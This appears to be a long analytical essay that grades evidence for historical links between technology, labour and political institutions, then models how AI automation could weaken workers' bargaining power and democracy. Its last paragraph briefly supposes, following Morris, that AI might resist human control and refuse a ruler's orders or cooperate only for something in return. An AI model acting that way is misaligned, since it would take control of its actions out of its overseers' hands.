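| Forced labour increases where workers are scarce | Bohemian tax register; Ethnographic Atlas | Value of labour | 1 country; 6 world regions | Bohemian villages with more land per household owed more work | Landlords there already had the power to coerce | B: fixed farm sizes make reverse causation unlikely |
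| Dictatorships last longer with oil income | Country records since 1800 | Appropriable surplus | 1 wave of nationalisations in dozens of countries | Oil had a clear effect only after governments took the profits | The Cold War ended soon afterwards | B: a narrow outcome and a datable cause |
| Cereals lead to more levels of government | Ethnographic Atlas; territories since 1000 CE | Appropriable surplus | About 6 regions with early large societies; 1 exchange of crops | Changes in crops after 1492 | Much of the effect came before farmers adopted the new crops | B: several kinds of test agree, but Seshat's does not |
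| Cavalry, iron and productive farming make states larger | Seshat | Military technology; surplus | 2 for cavalry: Eurasia and the Americas | Weapons predicted later size, but size did not predict later weapons | Cavalry spread from a single origin | B: states did not control when cavalry arrived, but it was close to one event |
| Wealth is less equal where land limits output | GINI project | Value of labour relative to property | 3 regions with enough sites of both kinds | The same contrast in Europe, Asia and South America | Signs of inequality helped experts classify some sites | C: a large difference, but no natural experiment |
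| Elites widen the vote when they need soldiers or workers | Country records since 1817 | Military technology; value of labour | At most 47 reforms | Reforms were most likely in wars with conscription | Many countries widened the vote without conscription | C: few reforms and several possible causes |
| Rulers share power when they need information or revenue | Standard Cross-Cultural Sample; 30 premodern states | Appropriable surplus; outside option | A few dozen | Uneven changes in yields after 1492 | No link between variable land and councils in Africa | C: the expected pattern, but a weak fit |
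| Values follow the plough or the main source of energy | Ethnographic Atlas; examples from three ages | Value of labour; energy | A few clusters of plough societies; 2 changes of energy source | Children of immigrants from plough countries | Geography could produce the same pattern | C for the plough, D for energy: only the plough has a statistical test |
| Moralizing gods appear after societies grow large | Seshat | None directly | About 6 regions | Scores for religion compared with later growth | Very little evidence from societies without writing | D: the result depends on how researchers fill the gaps |

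### Why narrow claims rank higher

The evidence from Bohemia concerns the days of work each village owed its landlord. If villages with less land per household had owed more, Domar's theory would have failed there, and nobody could have defended it by reinterpreting the outcome. Morris's claim about the values of farming societies is harder to refute. It covers attitudes to rank, wealth, violence and the sexes over thousands of years, so a defender can treat a society that doesn't fit, such as Athens, as a special case.

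Claims about whole types of society can also be tested only a few times. Morris's three ages contain two transitions. If hierarchy were equally likely to become more or less acceptable at each transition, a random guess would get both directions right one time in four. With ten independent transitions, it would get all ten right one time in 1,024.

Good natural experiments are hard to find, especially for war. Galor argues that people's capacity to cooperate affects whether a shock such as a drought leads to war. Societies that fought after a drought may therefore have been more cooperative to begin with, so these wars may not be good natural experiments, even though nobody chooses the weather. The arrival of cavalry is better evidence because it depended largely on distance from the steppe.

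A natural experiment doesn't guarantee a high grade either. The exchange of crops after 1492 changed how much yields varied from place to place, and this variation is supposed to have led to councils. But ethnographers described most of those councils centuries later. The data on cereals and government match the timing of the change better because they cover each territory at 50-year intervals.

The grade for cereals depends more on this exchange than on Opie and Atkinson's family tree of languages, which suggested that grain came before the state. A critique of their study, *Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses about the evolution*, argues that the method can't identify what caused states to form.

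Findings about size and hierarchy are better supported than findings about values, partly because size and hierarchy leave physical traces even where nobody could write. Another reason is that different values can serve the same purpose. A city might keep strangers honest through fear of gods, loyalty to a guild or efficient courts, so even if every large society needed cooperation, researchers couldn't deduce its people's beliefs from that need. A state that faced large armies, by contrast, had fewer substitutes for size.

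Turchin is more confident about religion. On his blog he calls the later Seshat analysis "a decisive rejection of the Big Gods theory (in all its variants)", though he adds that it isn't the final word. The analysis counts against the theory, but "decisive" is too strong while so many codes for small societies without writing are inferences.

### Shared data and shared authors

Several of the nine cases share data, so they are not nine independent pieces of evidence. The studies of war and of moralizing gods both use Seshat, and many of the same researchers worked on both. They also share some predictors, so a mistake in dating cavalry would affect both results. Murdock's two databases are an equally important source of overlap, because they supply data for the cases on forced labour, cereals, councils and the plough.

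Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos measured this kind of dependence within cliodynamics, the mathematical study of history. Turchin wrote or co-wrote 44 of the 127 works in their November 2026 review, but the other 83 have no connection to him. Sixteen of the 127 works take their data from Seshat or design their tests around it. Seshat's polities tend to be larger and more complex than those in comparable databases, so its patterns may not hold for small societies.

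The review is most critical of work on structural-demographic theory, the field's most studied idea. According to this theory, unrest grows when ordinary people become poorer, too many people compete for elite positions and the state runs short of money. Of 35 works on the theory, 16 apply it to particular cases, such as the fall of China's Qing dynasty, and only two were designed to test it. Most of the applications report that the theory fits, without defining what would have counted as a poor fit. In one of the tests, Georgescu examined industrial societies and found limits to how well the theory works outside agrarian societies.

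Some work in cliodynamics could have contradicted its authors' ideas. Kondor and Turchin tested whether exhausted soil could explain why early farming populations boomed and crashed, and concluded that it couldn't. The Seshat study of 17 possible causes also compared rival theories directly. The review leaves out most of the research behind the other seven cases, so its count of tests doesn't apply to them.

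Historians outside the Seshat project could help find errors in its data, but few engage with this kind of work. Scheidel looked up the 20 most recent works citing *Secular Cycles*, a 2009 book by Turchin and Sergey Nefedov, and found no conventional historical scholarship among them.

### One successful forecast

The best-known test of structural-demographic theory is a forecast. In 2010 Turchin wrote in Nature that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain the model behind it and assess the result. In outline, the model is

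political stress = popular distress × elite competition × state weakness

Popular distress rises when wages fall behind national income per person, more people live in cities, and more people are in their twenties. Elite competition rises when there are more elite members for each government job and when their incomes fall behind. State weakness is the national debt relative to national income, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. Political stress is the product of these three terms, so doubling all of them raises it eightfold.

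The model estimates the size of the elite from wages rather than counting its members directly, on the assumption that low wages leave a larger surplus and let more people become rich. Wages therefore affect two of the three terms. The size of the elite also counts twice, because a larger elite means more rivals for each job and less income for each member. If the elite grew by half and nothing else changed, elite competition would rise by a factor of 2.25. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos report that Stachowiak and Pasek, who reconstructed the index for Poland, questioned the mathematical form of the elite term.

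Turchin and Korotayev, using data through 2018, found that anti-government demonstrations and riots in the United States both became about ten times as frequent after 2010. Unrest in Britain followed the same pattern. The forecast of rising unrest deserves credit because unrest had been declining for decades, so anyone who extended the trend would have predicted calm.

But Turchin forecast only that instability would grow, not by how much. Unrest was already so low that it had more room to rise than to fall. It also rose in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had built a full model. Those increases fit the forecast, but they also suggest that a shared cause, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, may have raised unrest in all five countries.

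Turchin and Korotayev also describe a cycle of about 50 years that is not part of the theory. American unrest peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak was due around 2020. If this cycle is real, it could explain much of the American increase without the pressures in the model.

A simple calculation shows how little one success of this kind should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks that the theory has a 30% chance of being right. If it is right, the forecast has a 90% chance of success. If it is wrong, the chance is 50%, because unrest will either rise or fall. Then

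chance that the theory is right, given success = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 44%

Five independent successes would raise the figure to 89%. But Turchin and Korotayev accept that their cases aren't truly independent, so five countries in one decade may provide little more evidence than one. A better test would be to publish in advance a list of countries where the model predicts unrest and others where it predicts calm.

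The theory's historical record has a similar weakness. Turchin and Korotayev cite detailed studies of at least twenty crises, which can show that pressure built up before a revolution but not how often it built up without one. The 2010 forecast also concerned unrest under existing institutions, so it didn't test whether anyone can predict the institutions that follow a new technology.

### Slow change and coarse data

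The long-run databases are poor guides to the speed of change. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (Wand and Hoyer, 2022) used Seshat to estimate how long societies took to move from low to high complexity. Wand and Hoyer aligned 23 regions by the century each crossed the same threshold, then fitted one S-shaped curve to all of them. The period of rapid growth lasted about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 with looser definitions of its start and end. When they measured the regions separately, the median was 2,100 years.

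These figures leave out 12 regions that never crossed the threshold, including all those in Oceania, so they describe only places that eventually became complex. Few governments lasted through much of the change. Around the time a region crossed the threshold, its political institutions lasted about 500 years on average without a major break.

An AI transition might take years or decades, less than one of Seshat's century-long steps. Institutions wouldn't necessarily need centuries to adapt. Horses, iron and writing spread slowly, so much of the historical delay in institutional change may be the time these technologies took to arrive and improve.

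Studies with annual data have found faster changes. Governments extended the vote during wars fought with conscripts, and oil began to affect democracy within about ten years of the main wave of nationalisations. The cases on oil and voting are therefore better guides to how fast change happens, although they cover only modern states.

### Common tendencies and unusual paths

Even if societies tend to change in the same direction, individual ones may not follow the pattern. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* measures how much they differ, using 25 Seshat regions between 3800 BCE and 1800 CE. The method describes each society by its size and its capacity to process information, and fits an equation of the form

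change = average tendency + random variation

The average tendency and the random variation both depend on a society's current position. On average, societies grew in size and capacity. Random variation was larger among small societies than among large, complex ones, so small societies that started alike could more easily end up far apart.

The researchers also compared the probability of each region's history with the probability of the same history in reverse:

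irreversibility = ln(probability of actual order / probability of reverse order)

If the actual order is 20 times as probable as the reverse, the result is about 3. The result is 0 if the two are equally probable and negative if the reverse is more probable. Most of the 12 regions with enough data had a positive average, but several were near or below zero. Latium, the region around Rome, had an average close to zero. Its more typical changes followed the general direction, but its unusual ones went against that direction overall and almost cancelled out the typical ones.

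Societies therefore tended to become larger and more complex, but they could also become smaller and less complex. The researchers warn that their measure doesn't imply historical inevitability. They call a change unusual if it was improbable under their model, but a coding error or a cause that the model leaves out could also make a change look improbable.

They applied the same method to 148 modern countries, using annual data on democracy, inequality and income from 1992 to 2022. They then simulated a thousand possible paths for the United States, starting from its position in 1992. By 2022 the paths had spread over a wide range of levels of democracy and inequality, so the general pattern gave only a loose forecast thirty years ahead, even for a well-documented country.

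### Did people choose their institutions?

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow object more broadly to explaining institutions by technology. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), they argue that people with similar technology have chosen very different ways to live. They suggest that some foragers gathered in large, organised groups for part of the year and lived in small bands for the rest. Some farming peoples went thousands of years without a state, and some early cities show no clear sign of kings. Graeber and Wengrow believe that after the fall of Cahokia, a large settlement in what is now Illinois, people in eastern North America deliberately built institutions to prevent the return of overlords.

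In *Resetting History's Dial?*, Scheidel (2022) accepts much of this variety but denies that it refutes the long-run trends. He points out that large-scale societies first appeared only in regions where people had domesticated plants early, including the Fertile Crescent, northern China and Mesoamerica. Other regions of early domestication had crops that produced little food or were hard to store or seize, such as taro and bananas in New Guinea. This fits the theory about grain. About two thousand years ago, up to three-quarters of all people lived in four Eurasian empires, so societies without strong rulers covered much of the map but held a minority of the population.

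Scheidel doesn't think Cahokia's fall needs a special explanation. Early states collapsed in many parts of the world. Eastern North America also had few people and no horses, so people could easily leave a ruler and rulers struggled to extend their power.

Graeber and Wengrow write that how much weight to give freedom or determinism is "largely a matter of taste". Scheidel replies that researchers should try to answer the question by coding and analysing large amounts of data. He is right that they can measure part of the answer, but some of the results also support Graeber and Wengrow. Ahmed and Stasavage's model leaves most of the variation in councils unexplained, and a polity's hierarchy is only weakly related to how unequal its settlements were. The unexplained variation includes chance, measurement error and unrecorded causes, but it also leaves room for people's decisions to matter.

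Hoyer (2022), in *Introduction to Special Issue*, summarises other responses to the book. Morris (2022), in *Stop making sense*, complains that it has no method, although his own account of values also relies heavily on examples. Feinman (2022), in *Reframing Historical Rhymes from the Dawn of Everything*, welcomes its challenge to Western ideas of progress but finds no coherent alternative in it. Hoyer adds that Graeber and Wengrow mostly attack an older theory that every society passes through the same stages, and that current researchers also expect varied paths. Graeber died shortly before publication, and Wengrow could not accept an invitation to reply.

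Part of the disagreement may be about how long a choice can last. A community could reject kings for centuries until a neighbour with a larger army conquered it. Choice would then explain many of the differences between societies at any one time, while military competition would explain which societies survived.

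## What the regularities imply when machines do cognitive work

Most of the nine mechanisms depend on how much others gain from people's work, so a forecast has to begin with how machines change the value of that work. Cheap machines compete with some workers and make others more productive. They can also lower labour's share of income while raising wages.

### Wages and the labour share

Suppose an economy has 100 office workers and 100 physical workers, and that

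output = 100 × (½ × Cʳ + ½ × Pʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

C is the amount of cognitive work, P is the amount of physical work, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes 100 × √(C × P). Each worker earns what one more worker of the same kind would add to output. Without machines, output is 10,000 coins, everyone earns 50 and the labour share is 100%. Owners then install machines that do as much cognitive work as 300 people, so C rises from 100 to 400.

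| Ease of replacing one kind of work with the other | Output | Physical worker's wage | Office worker's wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Hard (σ = 0.5) | 16,000 | 128 | 8 | 85% |
| Moderate (σ = 1) | 20,000 | 100 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Easy (σ = 2) | 22,500 | 75 | 37.5 | 50% |

Physical workers gain in every case, and they gain most where cognitive work is a poor substitute for what they do. If owners kept adding machines, the labour share would fall towards zero when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, it would rise back towards 100%, because cognitive work would become so abundant that owners would earn almost nothing from the machines doing it.

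The table assumes that office workers can't change jobs. If they all moved to physical work and σ were 1, everyone would earn 61 coins, which is more than before the machines arrived, although the labour share would be only 50%.

Wages can still fall if workers and machines compete for something else that is scarce, such as buildings or land. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) includes such ordinary capital and treats all labour as one input. In its model, more AI lowers the labour share if σ, here the ease of replacing workers with AI, is above 1. More AI lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α, where α is ordinary capital's share of income. If α is a third, more AI raises wages but lowers the labour share when σ is between 1 and 3. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), which fits a similar production function to data from individual countries, also concludes that wages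 can rise as the labour share falls.

Von Knebel finds no conclusive evidence yet of how AI affects inequality. Many of the experts he cites warn that AI could increase it, but a 2024 report from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that AI had not affected inequality between occupations and may have reduced it within them.

### If people still do the physical work

When σ is 1 and there are no machines, a strike by either group in the example would stop production. Once machines are added, physical workers can still stop it, but a strike by every office worker would reduce output by only 13%. Officials, analysts, lawyers and managers would lose bargaining power in this way, while builders, nurses and soldiers would keep theirs or gain some.

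Some cognitive workers would do well. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), as AI improves, pay rises for workers whose skills complement it relative to pay for workers whose work it can replace. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) instead divides workers into cognitive and manual, and assumes that cognitive workers' pay advantage shrinks as AI spreads. Both could be right if AI replaced most office work but a few specialists became more valuable. Von Knebel notes that countries now compete for such specialists, but a government that needs only a few of them has little economic reason to educate everyone to a high level.

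Governments would have their own reasons to replace officials. In the model from *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), public services use more labour than private production, so higher wages make these services more expensive and automation makes them cheaper. A government that had to pay nurses and police officers more could save money by replacing clerks. It would also lose employees who might have refused an illegal order or told a journalist about it.

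AI would also make it easier for rulers to manage without honest advice. Von Knebel argues that democracies have been better at processing information, and that Soviet planners failed partly because they couldn't handle enough of it centrally. AI could remove much of that handicap, but not all of it, because people who fear a government would still have reason to give it false information.

Professionals who lose their jobs might protest. Automation could reduce the number of elite positions within a few years, and structural-demographic theory links competition for such positions to unrest. Few studies have properly tested the theory, so this is a reason for concern but not a reliable forecast.

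Nobody knows how long this stage would last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example based on the observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, take machines far more computation than reasoning does. In this example, the labour share falls from 100% to 50% after 11.5 years, when machines take over cognitive work, and to zero after 92 years, when they take over physical work. The gap of about 80 years assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computation as cognitive work and that computing capacity grows by 22% a year. If capacity doubled every year, the gap would be 23 years.

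### If machines also do the physical work and the fighting

If the owners in the example add machines that do the physical work of 300 people, output rises to 40,000 coins, everyone earns 50 again, and the labour share falls to 25%. With 19,800 machines divided equally between the two kinds of work, output reaches a million coins and people still earn 50 each. The labour share is then 1%, so a strike by every worker in the country would cost the owners almost nothing.

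Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result with many kinds of work. He assumes that AI can eventually do every job and that computing capacity keeps growing. Machines then take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food. People may keep some other jobs, perhaps in the arts or hospitality, but can't earn more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Wages stay positive and are higher on average than before AI, while labour's share of income falls towards zero.

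His prediction about wages is less secure than the one about the labour share. In his model, each extra unit of computing adds the same amount to output however much there already is, so people's work, which is worth the computing it saves, never loses value. If land or energy ran short, each extra machine would add less to output, and wages would fall too. This could end with a machine costing less than a worker's food, as in the example about forced labour.

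It may also take a long time for computing to far exceed human labour. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at 10²¹ operations per second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these figures, the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Even on the lower estimate for a brain, computing capacity would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match 8 billion people. The change would come sooner if AI could do the same work with less computation than a brain uses.

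Machines might not replace soldiers at the same time as other workers. If drones replaced soldiers while people still did most physical jobs, workers could hurt a government by striking but would find it harder to resist if it responded with violence. Small arms would probably not help them much. Von Knebel found little connection worldwide between democracy and private gun ownership. He notes that Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but rebels there still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

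### The nine cases side by side

| Case | People still do physical work and fight | Machines do nearly all work and fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Size of states | Large populations still provide military strength | States with few people can hold large territories |
| Cereals and hierarchy | More income comes from computing sites that others can tax or seize | Most income comes from such sites |
| Forced labour | Employers may coerce physical workers more | Forced labour for profit ends |
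| Inequality of wealth | Office workers fall behind owners | Owners' families pull away, and plagues no longer raise wages |
| Councils | Rulers need less information from subjects | Rulers need neither information nor taxes from them |
| Voting rights | Physical workers and soldiers can still win concessions | Strikes and military service win nothing |
| Oil income | Dictatorships last longer if they control income from AI | They also need fewer people who might desert them |
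| The plough and values | Strength may matter more in some of the remaining jobs | Neither sex has an advantage at work, but old norms may persist |
| Moralizing gods | Better surveillance reduces the need for watchful gods | States have less military need for beliefs that unite large populations |

In the right-hand column, the fall in the value of labour leads to one gain and several losses. Owners would have no reason to force people to work, but also no economic reason to consult them, educate them or let them vote. People could leave, but nobody would offer them anything to stay. The evidence that forced labour depends on the value of labour is somewhat better than the evidence that voting rights do, but that doesn't make the gain more likely than the losses. A ruler who no longer needs workers might still use force to remove them from land he wants.

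Historical cases give conflicting evidence about how employers would treat workers they badly needed while people still do physical work. The history of voting rights suggests employers would make concessions, but under serfdom they sometimes responded with force. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the result depends on whether the worker's output or his outside option rises more. Automation would raise the value of physical work while closing off office jobs, which is an unfavourable combination for workers. But a builder who can change employers would probably get a raise. The danger of force is greater for people who can't legally leave, such as prisoners or migrants whose visas tie them to one employer.

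The cases also conflict over what owners would fear from voters. Boix argues that the rich resist democracy less when they can move their capital abroad. AI software is easy to move, but the data centres and power stations that run it are not. Owners of software might therefore accept democracy more readily than owners of those facilities. That difference would matter little if the same few companies owned both.

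### Is democracy tied to industrial society?

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that democracy may be common only in the period between industrialisation and widespread automation. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years, and democracy has been common for only about 200. Other social trends have lasted for centuries and then reversed, including witch-hunting in early modern Europe and the growth of democracy in ancient Greece.

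He then adds an economic argument, largely based on Acemoglu and Robinson's work. Landed elites feared democracy because voters could easily divide up an estate. A car factory is harder to divide without ruining it, and factory owners benefited from educated workers. Industrial elites also had more to fear from refusing reform, since crowds gathered easily in cities and unrest could disrupt long supply chains. Automation would remove most of these reasons to accept democracy. Elites would also have more to lose from it, because a population living on welfare payments might demand heavy redistribution from people who had visibly done nothing to earn their wealth.

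Garfinkel estimates a 65% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming at least a million people exist then and largely govern themselves. He first put the chance at 80%, and he called the revised figure mostly made up.

The historical part of Garfinkel's argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on which societies he compares. Hunter-gatherers have existed for far longer than states, and many had no rulers who could give orders, so someone who includes them could call dictatorship the exception. Counting only rich industrial countries would make democracy look normal. Garfinkel also gives examples of trends that lasted, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, but he doesn't count how many lasted and how many reversed.

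Without such a count, one can use a rule of thumb for trends about which nothing is known except their age:

chance of lasting T more years = age / (age + T)

The rule gives a 200-year-old trend a 17% chance of lasting another thousand years, which is close to Garfinkel's original estimate. But it gives the same chance to industrial production, which is about as old, and few people expect factories to disappear. Knowing why a trend began is much more informative than knowing its age, so Garfinkel's forecast depends mainly on his economic argument.

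That argument explains why elites accepted democracy better than it explains why democracies survive. Democracy outlived the mass army, and established democracies have habits and institutions that make them hard to overthrow. Garfinkel doubts that these could last for centuries without the conditions that produced them. He may be right, but no country has completely lost those conditions, so there is no case to check. He also mentions two ways automation could help democracy. Very rich elites might mind taxes less, and machines could count votes and enforce laws in ways that are hard to corrupt, although the same machines could also make a dictatorship hard to remove.

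Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion from a wider review. He describes two ways democracy could end. In one, rising inequality makes redistribution more costly to elites just as they stop needing workers. In the other, automated weapons make revolts easier to crush, and governments no longer rely on citizens to fight. He adds that the most stable dictatorships might be those that paid generous benefits, as the Gulf states do, because they would also have popular support.

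Von Knebel's review is useful because it covers advantages of democracy that Garfinkel leaves out. Democracies have won a large share of their wars, partly because their soldiers were motivated and partly because their leaders chose wars more carefully. Automated armies would make the first advantage irrelevant. They might weaken the second too, since voters have less reason to punish a leader for a war in which none of their relatives die. But von Knebel admits that there are few cases and many possible confounding causes, and the evidence he reviews is mixed on some points, including whether democracies innovate more.

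### Seizable resources, weapons and blocked exits

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) calls a society a "Goliath" if one group dominates others through violence. According to *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, he thinks three conditions produce such societies: resources that are easy to see, store and steal; weapons that a few people can monopolise; and land that is hard to leave. Today, the resources include data and fossil fuels, the weapons include nuclear weapons and autonomous drones, and borders backed by mass surveillance make land hard to leave. Kemp warns of a "Silicon Goliath" in which algorithms crush democracy and freedom.

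These conditions correspond closely to appropriable surplus, military technology and the outside option. Kemp's list doesn't include the value of labour, so under his theory domination could grow while employers still needed workers. This makes his warning relevant sooner than Garfinkel's.

The historical evidence for the theory has a gap. Kemp used Seshat and other sources to build a database of how long states lasted. Wismayer says it covers 300 states, while Kemp's publisher says it covers more than 440 societies. Such a list can show how states end. According to Wismayer, their risk of ending rises for about 200 years and then stays high. But to test what causes domination, researchers also need places that had all three conditions and didn't produce a dominating state. Because most farming societies had something worth stealing, Kemp's claim that every political entity grew from at least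 one of the conditions is easy to satisfy.

Data is also a poor modern equivalent of grain, because copying data leaves the owner's original intact, while stealing grain deprives the farmer of food. Chips and power stations are closer equivalents, since two people can't use the same capacity at once and the equipment is hard to hide.

Kemp is more hopeful about collapse than most historians. He points out that people in the Mediterranean grew taller after the fall of the western Roman Empire, and argues that ordinary people often did better after a state collapsed. They could do so because they knew how to grow their own food. People who lived on payments from an automated economy would be much less able to support themselves if it collapsed. As peaceful remedies, Kemp proposes juries of randomly chosen citizens to decide questions such as whether to test a dangerous weapon, and a $10 million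 limit on personal wealth. Neither would be easy to introduce after people had lost their bargaining power.

### Why past trends may mislead

Ian Morris, whose theory of values is based on three ages of history, doubts that anyone can extend the pattern in detail. In a 2023 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that his index of social development rose by about 900 points between the last ice age and today, and that if recent trends continued, it would reach about 5,000 within a century. He doesn't claim to know what such a world would be like, and compares us to people in the sixteenth century, who couldn't have asked the right questions about our world.

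Morris illustrates the problem with an old story about a turkey. A farmer feeds the turkey every morning for more than 300 days, so it concludes that mornings are safe, but then he kills it for Thanksgiving. More days of data would only have made the turkey more confident. The historical databases have a similar limitation, because human labour was necessary in every century they cover. Morris therefore looks for the forces behind a trend and those that could interrupt it.

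Horses are his example of such an interruption. Their numbers grew for thousands of years as people found new uses for them, then fell by more than 90% in the twentieth century after engines replaced them. Until about 1900, the data would have shown that economic growth was good for horses. The example shows that a long correlation can reverse completely when the reason for it disappears. The comparison with people is limited, though, because people own property, vote, and decide for themselves whether to have children.

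Morris also notes that earlier collapses were local. When states in the eastern Mediterranean fell around 1200 BCE, other regions carried on, and the Mediterranean eventually recovered. He now sees a single global experiment, with no region outside it that could start again if it fails. This is also a problem for researchers, because if the whole world automates at once, they have one case and no comparison group.

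### How people might keep power without being needed

The strongest reason for optimism is that most adults in democracies can already vote. They could tax the owners of machines, or vote to own some of the machines themselves, while governments still depended on voters' work. Delay would be risky, because in research Von Knebel cites, only about a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once they began to grow more autocratic. In the same research, economic development made this decline less likely to start but didn't help stop it.

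Shared ownership of the machines would make a large difference to incomes. In the example where machines do only cognitive work and σ is 1, they earn 7,500 coins. Dividing this equally among the 200 people gives each person 37.5 coins and brings an office worker's total to 62.5, more than before the machines arrived. When there are 19,800 machines, each person's share is 4,950 coins and the wage is 50, so a person's income depends almost entirely on who owns the machines.

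But ownership is a legal right that someone has to enforce. An interview published by Wilbin compares future owners to kings who once owned everything in theory and ended up as figureheads with little of the wealth. People who neither produced anything nor made the decisions might lose control of a machine economy in the same way. Pensioners are a more encouraging comparison, since they live on what they own and keep it, but they also vote, and younger workers expect to retire under the same rules.

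If competition between AI suppliers lowered prices, only people with income to spend would benefit, so competition would do more good while people still earned wages than after machines had taken nearly all jobs. Competition could also give citizens cheap AI of their own, which they might use to read government accounts, organise protests or get the legal advice that only the rich can afford now. But a government with a thousand times as much computing power could use AI to watch them, so the balance of power between citizens and government would depend on how evenly computing power was distributed.

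Von Knebel discusses forecasts that autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. Rulers would then have reason to fear their citizens again, and might share power to keep the peace. But terrorists could buy the weapons too, so this would be a dangerous way to protect democracy.

All these arguments assume that people control the machines. Morris thinks machine intelligence is better understood as a new kind of being than as a product, and doubts that people could stop its development or control it. If he is right, a ruler who replaced his officials and soldiers with AI would still depend on the AI's cooperation, which it might refuse or give only in return for something. It might protect citizens from the ruler, or it might need neither. Past rulers also depended on soldiers who could turn against them, but those soldiers had families, needed food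 and eventually died, and no society in Seshat had an army and civil service that could copy themselves.
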